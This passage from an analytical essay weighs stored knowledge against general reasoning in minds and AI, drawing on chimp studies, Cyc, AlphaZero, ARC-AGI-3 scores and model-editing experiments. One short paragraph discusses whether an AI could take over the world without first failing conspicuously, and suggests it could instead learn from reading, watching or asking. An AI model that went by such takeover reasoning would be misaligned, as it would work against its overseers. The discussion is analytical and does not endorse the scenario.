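However, the wheel is fairly easy to improve by trial and error. Each weight can go in 12 positions, so there are 12⁴, or 20,736, possible arrangements, and a chain of five students gets 25 attempts. If they chose arrangements at random and remembered the fastest one, it would be in the top 4 percent on average. Finding a good bow or a seaworthy canoe this way would take much longer, because there are far more ways to build one and nearly all of them fail. The experiment therefore can't show that people made such things without much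 causal reasoning.

Repeats of the experiment have also raised doubts about the claim that understanding did not improve. François Osiurak and colleagues ran a version in Lyon and concluded that technical reasoning matters. People who worked with the wheel came to understand it better, even when nobody passed anything on to them. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains of five, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The wheel's speed rose by about 0.87 meters per hour with each attempt. They also graded each participant's written theory from 0 to 4, and the grades rose by about 0.39 per person over the first four people in a chain. Grades fell for the fifth person, who knew that nobody would read the theory.

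People with better theories tended to build faster wheels, but scores on the test with pairs of wheels were unrelated to either. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was a poor measure of what participants had learned, since they had practiced building wheels but were tested on comparing them. This is a serious problem for the original claim, which relied on that test. The new measure also has a weakness, because every participant after the first had read the previous person's theory, so some of the improvement in the theories may be copying.

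Högberg and colleagues add that participants in all three versions had a Western education, already knew some physics, and adjusted the weights through a computer. Some were surprised to learn that there was a real wheel in front of them. These conditions do not closely resemble growing up among people who hunt with bows.

The value of understanding may also appear only when something changes. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people can copy a technique successfully as long as the situation stays the same, but that adapting it to new materials or a new environment often requires knowing why it works. The students in Lille never had to adapt in this way, because the wheel and the track were the same for everyone. A student who understood both principles would have had an advantage if Derex and colleagues had switched to a wheel with six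 spokes.

### Who invents

Even if most people copy most of what they do, someone has to come up with new ideas, and people differ greatly in how often they do. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked the patent records of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records and, for some of them, childhood test scores. Children who did very well at mathematics in third grade were much more likely than others to become inventors, which fits the view that individual ability drives progress.

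But children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes, and differences in early test scores explained less than a third of this gap. Where children grew up also affected what they invented. Those from an area that specialized in one technology were more likely to patent inventions in it. A general talent for invention would not explain why children who lived near medical device makers went on to invent medical devices. They seem to have picked up specific information, or at least specific interests, from the people around them.

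Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since many new ideas are never patented and some patents are worthless. Like the studies of job performance, this study compares people within a single society, where all the inventors had inherited mathematics, engineering and the idea of a patent.

### The ability to absorb a culture

Other animals live alongside human culture without absorbing much of it, which suggests that the learner matters as well as the information. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a series of tests to 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tests about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, the children and the chimpanzees were each right about 68 percent of the time and the orangutans about 59 percent. The children were right about 74 percent of the time on tests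 of social skills, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching, and the apes about half as often.

Henrich and others take this as evidence that young children have no great advantage in general reasoning and differ from apes mainly in their talent for learning from others. But the children were toddlers, while many of the apes were much older, and the gap in physical reasoning becomes enormous as children develop. The tests can't show whether the gap grows because children absorb more culture or because their brains mature. The apes also had to learn from humans rather than other apes, which may have disadvantaged them on the social tests.

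Raising an ape in a human home gives it more of the information that a child gets. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their infant son, Donald. For nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua was ahead at first on many tasks, but she never learned to say a word, and Donald began to imitate her food calls. One chimpanzee is a small sample, and chimpanzees have poor control over their voices. But apes that were taught sign language in later projects also learned only modest vocabularies and little grammar, so access to a culture is not enough without a brain that can absorb it.

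The essay *Limits to Learning* applies Henrich's argument to AI and takes it much further, claiming that data fundamentally limits intelligence in any kind of mind and that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none." It argues that humans pulled ahead because they evolved to imitate constantly, which let each generation keep what earlier ones had found out. As an example of how much people learn from others, it gives counting, which children learn so early that it seems innate. The Romans used clumsy numerals for centuries without inventing the system that replaced them, which came from abroad.

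The examples support the claim that individuals invent very little of what they know, but not the claim that individual humans and chimpanzees are about equally intelligent. According to the essay, evolution gave humans larger brains and prepared them to absorb culture quickly, so the learners themselves differ. The essay also suggests that a cat's brain could be as good a language model as GPT-4 if someone could adjust its connections directly, but it offers no evidence for this.

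*Limits to Learning* asks readers whether they would rather have early access to all the research papers of the next 50 years or an immediate IQ of 200. Many people would choose the papers, since they would contain experimental results that no amount of thinking could replace. But the papers would only help someone who could understand them, and Gua could not. The better choice depends on how much ability and information the person already has, as with the sides of the rectangle.

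The essay also argues that an AI could not do something unprecedented, such as take over the world, without first collecting the necessary data by trying and conspicuously failing. The AI would need the data, but it would not necessarily have to get them through its own failures. It could read what people learned from theirs, watch without acting, or ask. King never mastered preparing nardoo by trial and error, and he survived because the Yandruwandha already knew how to live there.

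## The record of AI systems built on stored knowledge and on general learning

Engineers can choose how much information to build into a program, whereas researchers can't raise a child without inherited information. Over the past sixty years, engineers have built some programs that started with millions of hand-written facts and others that started with almost none. These programs also differed in many other ways and ran on very different computers, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of which approach works on which problems.

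### Rules borrowed from experts

In 1965, Joshua Lederberg, Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford began work on Dendral, a program that works out how the atoms in a molecule are connected. A molecule with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N could have almost 43 million structures. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) lists how many of these remained as the program received more kinds of chemical knowledge. The last column converts each reduction into bits.

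| Knowledge added | Structures left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 | (starting point) |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 | 1.5 |
| Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum | 1,284,792 | 3.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 0.3 |
| Rules for reading an NMR spectrum | 1 | 20.0 |

First principles contributed the least, though they might have contributed more if they had come first, since the earlier rules probably reflect some of the same chemistry. The last 20 bits came from combining a measurement with a set of rules for interpreting it. The measurement was an NMR spectrum, which records how a molecule responds to radio waves in a magnetic field. A chemist needs the rules to read the spectrum, and needs the spectrum because the rules contain no information about this particular molecule. The chemist can reuse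 the rules on the next sample but has to take a new measurement.

Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of the subject. By 1987 engineers had built thousands of "expert systems" on this principle, and 50 to 1,000 rules were often enough for competence at a narrow task. Outside that task the systems could fail absurdly. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in an old car with reddish spots.

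### Eurisko and its fleet

Douglas Lenat had reached the same conclusion by building programs meant to make discoveries. The first, AM (1976), started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, but then stopped producing new ideas. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics. His next program, Eurisko, could revise its heuristics as well as its concepts.

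Eurisko became famous for winning a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game in which each player designs a fleet of warships on a fixed budget. Lenat entered the rules, and the program designed fleets overnight. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* describes how the program simulated a battle, analyzed the result, adjusted the fleets and tried again. It found, for instance, that ships could easily carry enough armor to withstand energy guns. Eurisko won in 1981 with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, while most players brought about 20 large ones. The organizers changed the rules, and Lenat and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

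Abstract rules helped Eurisko in the Traveller tournament. According to Lenat, it had learned from designing computer chips that symmetry is useful, so it made its fleets symmetrical. But Lenat went through its heuristics every morning and deleted the bad ones, and he gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS Win* goes further and argues that Lenat probably won the tournament himself, using Eurisko as a tool to run the tedious simulations.

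Eurisko also had an advantage over any real admiral because the rulebook completely described the world in which its ships fought. It could find the result of any battle by simulating it, which took only some computer time.

### Cyc: common sense by hand

Eurisko eventually ran out of ideas too. Lenat thought people avoid this because they know enough about many different things to always find a new analogy. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) explained in *CYC* that the system would need both the contents of an encyclopedia and the common sense that its writers assume, such as the fact that nothing can be in two places at once. They expected learning to become easier as the system grew. For example, a program that knows about warfare and medicine could use a rule about infiltrating an enemy army to suggest a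 similar one for fighting bacteria.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc works. Its staff write each piece of knowledge as a sentence in formal logic. Suppose someone asks Cyc whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with the rules until it reaches a contradiction. Because each rule has exceptions, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof, but Cyc can show every step.

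Cyc's staff read ordinary sentences to find out what people take for granted. When a sentence says that a horse went into a barn "while its head was still wet," readers know that the wet head is the horse's, so Cyc needed to be told that horses have heads and barns don't. Before entering a fact, the staff generalized it as far as they could without making it false, for example from horses to animals.

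General rules saved Cyc's staff a great deal of work. A list of every pair of different individuals, such as Mickey Mouse and Bullwinkle the Moose, would need more than 10²⁰ entries, and a list showing which of the 10,000 most common kinds of living things share no members would need about 100 million. Cyc instead uses a single rule that two biological groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. But the rule works only with the classification of living things, which took biologists centuries to compile. The staff mostly entered rules of thumb like this one, and Cyc looks up many particular facts elsewhere.

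General reasoning turned out to be of little use to Cyc. The system has more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, including one that balances chemical equations and one that handles chains of locations (Austin is in Texas, which is in the United States). It also had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat noticed that the prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and he turned it off around 2013. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. This is good evidence that this kind of general reasoning is impractical on a large store of knowledge, though a better general method might have been more useful.

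According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc accumulated about 30 million assertions, which took about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is roughly $7 per assertion, or 60 assertions per person per working day. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that Cyc's customers included the CIA and Goldman Sachs, which wanted help preventing terrorism and detecting insider trading. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that would find patients for clinical studies and explain why it chose them.

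These services are useful, but Lenat had expected Cyc to reach a point where it could learn on its own by reading. Lenat (1995) wrote that hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years were very high. Liu concludes that the breakthrough never came.

Cyc's failure counts against Lenat's specific prediction that a program with enough facts and ordinary logic would begin to learn quickly. It doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant, because the project may have had too little knowledge or the wrong kind, or may have stored it in a form that made learning difficult.

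### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. They disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson emphasized content, the vast number of particular insights that a mind or a society accumulates. He found Lenat's theory plausible and admired Cyc. Yudkowsky emphasized architecture, the general design of the thinking. He proposed replacing every English word in such a system with a meaningless symbol to see what it could still do, and expected that Cyc could then do only a little counting and logic.

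Yudkowsky and Hanson both appealed to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argued that humans dominate the planet because of a better mental architecture. Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) instead attributes this dominance to humans becoming good enough at passing on what they learned for insights to accumulate. The post predicts that superintelligences will exist and that their abilities will come mainly from content and computing power.

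Later events have tested several of their predictions:

- **Cyc.** Yudkowsky was right. Hanson thought that AI systems would be able to use Cyc's tidy database well before they could use ordinary human writing, and the opposite happened. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc "still doesn't learn fast" and might have the wrong content or format.
- **Computing power.** Hanson was right that it would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Such a program may be possible, but the actual progress since then has depended on enormous increases in computing power.
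- **Shared designs.** Yudkowsky expected AI systems to be too different from one another to share improvements easily. Hanson expected their designs to converge, and most leading systems now use some form of the transformer. An improvement made for text often helps with images too. But two language models trained separately still can't simply exchange what they know, so this prediction was only partly right.
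- **Human content.** Hanson expected an AI to need much of what civilization has accumulated, and today's most general systems learned from a large share of everything people have written.
- **A few big ideas or many small ones.** This is hard to score. The transformer is one simple idea that turned out to work in many domains, which fits Yudkowsky's view. Turning it into a good product took hundreds of minor improvements, which fits Hanson's.

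Hanson's general outlook did somewhat better overall, even though the project he chose as an example did badly. But nobody in the debate described anything much like a language model.

### Language models have both

A large language model has both the general learning algorithm and the general data from the first section's two formulas for general intelligence. Its basic training procedure predicts the next piece of text, then adjusts the network's numbers to make the right answer more likely. Programmers have written working versions for small models in several hundred lines of code. The same procedure works on poems, chemistry papers and computer programs. But the text the model learns from runs to trillions of words, and the trained network can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Nearly all of the difference between a trained model and an untrained one therefore comes from people's writing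 and the computation used to learn from it.

The models also learned much of the common sense that Cyc's staff had entered by hand. Lenat pointed out that writers rarely mention that horses have heads. But in millions of sentences "its head" follows an animal and "its roof" follows a building, and a network that learns this pattern will make better predictions. Cyc's staff worked from the same kind of evidence but had to read it one sentence at a time.

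Language models succeeded partly because they finally had enough knowledge, which supports the general-data view. But Cyc also had a lot of knowledge, and people with the general-algorithm view can correctly point out that it lacked a good way to learn. We can't tell from the success of language models which ingredient matters more, because nobody has built an equally capable model that learned from only a little text. Researchers can at least try to separate stored facts from general procedures by experimenting on the insides of language models.

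### "The Bitter Lesson"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument against hand-built knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first, but that simple methods that could use more computing power eventually overtook these programs. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Speech recognition moved from rules about words and the human vocal tract to statistical learning, and computer vision moved from hand-designed edge detectors to neural networks. Sutton advised building in methods for making discoveries rather than the discoveries themselves.

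Cyc is a good example of what Sutton warned against. But "The Bitter Lesson" is about how a system should acquire knowledge, and says little about how much knowledge a successful system ends up with. A speech recognizer trained on thousands of hours of recordings contains more information about English pronunciation than a linguist could type in.

Rodney Brooks replied that people were still building knowledge into AI systems. The vision networks that Sutton cited, for example, are designed to recognize a cat equally well anywhere in a picture, and they learned from photographs that people had labeled. This is a fair objection to the idea that human insight has become unnecessary. But such a design principle takes far fewer bits to specify than a catalog of cats, so it supports building in a few general biases more than it supports Cyc.

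### What AlphaZero started with

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It started by playing against itself almost at random. It chose moves by searching possible continuations, and adjusted its neural network to predict both the search's choices and the final result. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. After about four hours of training, it had overtaken Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, and the rest were draws.

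Yudkowsky had already cited a predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as evidence for his side, because it discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Hanson answered that this was only weak evidence, since he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content.

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of the game, although the system is often said to have begun with no knowledge. In chess the rules are a complete and exact model of the world. They determine which moves are possible, what position each move leads to, and who has won. The agents in the theorem by Richens and colleagues had to contain at least an approximate table of what each action does, and AlphaZero had a perfect one from the start. It lacked only the result of a very long computation, which self-play approximated efficiently.

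DeepMind's next program, MuZero, is a stricter test because it planned ahead without using the rules and had to learn its own model of how the game would continue. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. So an agent can do without a built-in world model, but only by getting the same information another way. MuZero got it by playing millions of games in a simulator that enforced the rules and provided the legal moves at each turn and the final result.

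Few real problems come with such a simulator. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess during training, which would take about 5,000 years if played one after another at an hour each. Self-play could have taught Burke and Wills to prepare nardoo only if someone had first written a simulator that included the plant's enzyme and its effects on the body, and that person would already have known the answer.

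Self-play alone has a mixed record even in video games. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached a professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating human games. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 the same year, learned without human games, but its designers gave it extra rewards for things they knew were useful, such as collecting gold. Both programs could practice in the real game as much as their makers could afford.

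### Puzzles that make facts useless

Another way to separate reasoning from knowledge is to test a system on problems where knowledge doesn't help, as the ARC-AGI tests try to do. They grew out of François Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

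A program called CompressARC solves some of these puzzles by relying mainly on a preference for simplicity. It starts each puzzle with random settings, having seen no other puzzle, and looks for the shortest description of the examples, much as Solomonoff's predictor would with unlimited computing power. ARC Prize (2025), the organization behind the tests, reports that the program solved 20 percent of an evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card. Its design includes some assumptions, such as that the colors are interchangeable, but it is a rare case of a program that gets useful results from a few examples and almost nothing else.

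The third version consists of small games, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to exclude prior knowledge from them. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and gets no instructions or stated goal. The games assume only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act on purpose. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and green never means "go." The designers also compared the games for similarity. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

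When the test launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent, although people could solve every game. A game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it, so a typical person would not necessarily solve them all. The AI score depends on efficiency as well as success, and a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only a quarter of the credit for that level. Even so, the scores were very low. In a game with five levels, a model that matched the human baseline on the easy first level and then got stuck would have scored 6.7 percent.

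By the autumn the picture had changed completely:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Not reported |

The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores are from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize found that the model wrote its own compact notation for each game. A typical note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing. The model also expressed the game's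 mechanics as logical rules, so it was forming abstract hypotheses about worlds it had only just entered.

The two setups show the importance of memory. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. The same model scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in the adapted one, so prior knowledge can't explain the difference. Like the agents in the corridor studied by Yamin and colleagues, the model had to remember what it had found out about its world.

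How much the models' training helped is less clear. ARC Prize believes that earlier models had learned a lot about the first two tests in training. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, given only grids of numbers, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although nobody had mentioned the test or its colors. Developers could also have trained later models on many invented games resembling those in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize keeps the scored games private and deliberately made them different from the public examples, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

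Preparation by researchers can greatly raise an AI system's score. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on two of the public games. When given tools and strategies that researchers had designed around a few sample games, it scored 97.1 percent on one of the two and still zero on the other.

The test also can't exclude everything a player already knows. Anyone who has played a few video games expects the object that moves when they press a key to represent them, and expects the first level to teach the controls. The human participants had this kind of knowledge, and the models had been trained on text describing it. So the test excludes most particular facts but still lets players use a lot of general experience with games.

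Even assuming no special preparation, the results support only the conclusion that current models can discover the rules of a small unfamiliar world about as efficiently as people can, or more so. ARC Prize itself notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. Most can be solved in minutes, so they can't contain many independent facts. They test whether an agent can find a general rule, but not whether it can then learn a large number of separate facts.

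### Mathematics

Mathematical reasoning can be arbitrarily hard, yet it requires almost no facts about the physical world. If strong reasoning can do without world-specific information in any field, it should be able to do so in mathematics.

By 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, covers one that had been open for decades. A rotation of ordinary space maps its axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space (a bounded operator on a separable complex Hilbert space) also maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero alone, into itself. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that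 proves the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Another example is the 1939 Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn each point's coordinates into new ones. According to the conjecture, if such a map changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

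There are two possible explanations for these results besides the general-algorithm view. One is that the models had absorbed more of the mathematical literature than any human mathematician has read. That literature contained useful precedents, since Per Enflo and Charles Read had already constructed operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces. But the answers themselves were not in the literature, so the models must have done more than retrieve them.

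The mathematical literature, like much of what a chess master knows, is mostly the saved result of other people's thinking. Little of it is world-specific information, though some is, such as which problems mathematicians consider important. If the models' success depends on this literature, that shows that stored knowledge matters, but not that facts about the world do.

The other explanation is that mathematics can be checked automatically. A developer can have a model attempt millions of problems, run the answers through a checker and reward whatever works, which gives the model something like AlphaZero's rulebook. In 2025 ARC Prize argued that AI could reliably automate tasks where the underlying model already had enough knowledge of the subject and where something could verify the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. (Whether AI improves only at what it can practice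 in this way matters for forecasts of AI risk.)

A checker isn't enough on its own, though. Each verdict of "valid" or "invalid" gives at most one bit of information. A five-page paper has perhaps 15,000 characters, and even at only one bit per character there would be about 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible papers of that length. That is far too many to check one by one, so the model has to propose good candidates. Training against a checker can improve its proposals, but the resulting skill still has to apply to a problem that nobody has solved.

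The available results don't show how much of that skill comes from reading and how much from practice, because the leading models have had a great deal of both. If a model trained on only a small part of mathematics rediscovered the rest, that would be much better evidence for a general ability to reason. Success in mathematics also doesn't automatically carry over to subjects where the answers depend on facts. A proof checker can't verify a new drug proposed by a model, so however well the model reasons, someone will have to test what the drug does to patients.

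## Experiments that separate facts from reasoning in language models

In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed removing most of a language model's facts while keeping its problem-solving methods. He argued in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that training on internet text fills a network with knowledge but also builds general procedures for finding patterns and solving problems. Karpathy wants a "cognitive core" that has these procedures and looks up facts.

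Karpathy suspects that stored facts hinder language models, because the models rely on them too much. A model can memorize a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do, and Karpathy thinks that people's poor memories force them to look for general patterns. He guessed that in 20 years a core with about a billion parameters could hold a productive conversation and detect when it needed to look something up. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and leading models have about a trillion.) Patel thought the core might be much smaller. An earlier post by Karpathy, which *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes, put it at a few billion parameters, and *A Technique of Pure Reason* had suggested a similar idea a few weeks before the post.

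A billion parameters is small only compared with today's models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that networks can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter, so a billion parameters could hold 250 to 500 megabytes. Even if Karpathy is right, the core could contain far more than a few compact principles.

His hypothesis would gain strong support if a small model with a search engine matched models hundreds of times its size on unfamiliar problems in medicine and law as well as mathematics. It would be hard to defend if models reasoned worse whenever they lost facts, or if small models knew too little to search well.

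### Larger networks or more text

Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between a larger network and more text. For example, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations are enough to train a network with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion.

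Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, looked for the best balance between network size and amount of training data at nine compute budgets, the largest 500 times the one in this example. They trained networks with 40 million to 8 billion parameters and measured how much probability each assigned to the right answers on factual questions and programming tasks. For the same amount of compute, the best network for factual questions was larger and trained on less data than the best network for programming.

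The mix of training text might have caused this, since 58 percent of it was rich in facts and only 20 percent was code. Roberts and colleagues varied the mix at the smallest compute budget. Adding text relevant to either skill increased the network size that worked best for that skill. But when the shares of relevant text were equal, factual questions still needed more parameters than programming did. They suggest that facts are harder to compress than code.

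Programming is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning because it also requires many facts, such as the names of library functions. The difference was also modest. Testing the wrong mix of skills changed the parameter count that appeared best by more than 30 percent at the smallest budget and by more than 10 percent at the three largest. That matters to developers, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold reduction Karpathy has in mind.

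Li's results suggest that better engineering doesn't reduce the space facts take up. Li assembled 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the year an obscure institution was founded. If there are 500 plausible years, a model has to store about 9 bits to get the answer right. Across 93 models of known size, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91 percent of the variation.

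By one estimate, models' general ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If factual recall had kept up, factual scores for models of a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li measured a rise of 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong, which probably strengthened the link between size and score but doesn't obviously explain the lack of progress over time.

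### A small model that is good at mathematics

Reasoning seems to need far fewer parameters than factual knowledge. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an existing 3-billion-parameter programming model on worked solutions from stronger models, then rewarded it for correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and science. The table compares the resulting model with others on a mathematics contest and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

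| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 87.6 |

VibeThinker matched models hundreds of times its size at mathematics but fell well behind them in science. In recent programming contests, it passed all the tests on 123 of 128 first attempts, one more than GPT-5.2. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers can compress reasoning about problems whose answers can be checked into a small network, whereas broad knowledge requires many parameters.

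Of these experiments, this one best supports Karpathy's view. However, size doesn't explain the whole gap in science, because Qwen3.5-4B is almost as small and scored 6 points higher than VibeThinker. Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of training data for VibeThinker. Contest mathematics also requires few facts, so a high score there doesn't show that the model could reason equally well about a legal dispute.

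In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) had 15 models answer questions immediately and then again after reasoning step by step. They counted accuracy on the quick answers as knowledge and any improvement as reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, reasoning raised scores by an average of 19 points in mathematics and lowered them by 3 in political science.

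Some of the smallest models gained nothing from reasoning overall. Reasoning corrected 29 percent of the wrong answers from the smallest LLaMA model, which has a billion parameters, but made 53 percent of its right answers wrong. For the version with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 38 percent and 7 percent. So a model of about the size Karpathy suggested may have the procedures but be unable to use them reliably, although VibeThinker shows that better training can help a lot.

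The method doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning. A network can do some reasoning before it writes anything, and a model that already gets 80 percent right has little room to improve. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning first can also help models produce facts they otherwise fail to retrieve, and less capable models benefit more. Some of what Yang and colleagues count as reasoning may therefore be better access to knowledge.

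### Deleting what few inputs use

Researchers can also remove part of a single model and see which abilities it loses. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this with OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). They wanted to remove the parts that let the model recite memorized text, without first locating where each passage was stored.

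One method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply a network's prediction error rises as one component of its weights changes. Suppose one component has a curvature of 1 on every passage, while another has a curvature of 1,000 on one passage in a million and 0 on the rest. The second component matters greatly for that one passage, but its average curvature is only 0.001. Components with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for storing particular memories, while those with high average curvature are probably used across many inputs.

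The procedure has four steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix, record the signals going in and the gradients coming back, which measure how the error depends on the matrix's output.
2. Find the main directions of variation in each set of records, and rewrite the matrix as a sum of components that each link one input direction to one output direction.
3. Estimate the average curvature of each component as λ × μ, where λ is the amount of variation along its output direction and μ is the amount along its input direction.
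4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60 percent of the total, and set the others to zero.

Merullo and colleagues applied this to three of the model's later layers. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9 percent of a set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterward it could complete 3.4 percent. They then compared its performance on other tasks with that of the original model:

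| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text provided (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The model could still answer open-book questions because it only had to find the answer in the text it was given, a procedure that works on almost any text. Recalling who runs a particular company requires a link between that company and a person, which the model uses for little else. Accuracy on company chief executives, one of the rarest kinds of fact tested, fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed.

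The damage to arithmetic is more surprising. In one problem, the model had to add up the sheep in three cities. The original and edited versions wrote exactly the same reasoning and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but the original answered 260 and the edited version answered 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized arithmetic problems, or that precise calculation depends on components that few other tasks use.

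Under either explanation, the edit separated what many inputs use from what few inputs use, rather than abstract reasoning from particular facts. Such a method can group a common fact with a general rule, as epiplexity can. The edit damaged addition more than factual recall, although addition is as abstract as anything the model learned, and the model could still name the largest city in France. The experiment does show that a model can lose many rare facts and still follow an argument.

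The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which means it was roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely options instead of 19. The model still had most of its facts, so this experiment doesn't show whether its logic would survive the loss of the rest.

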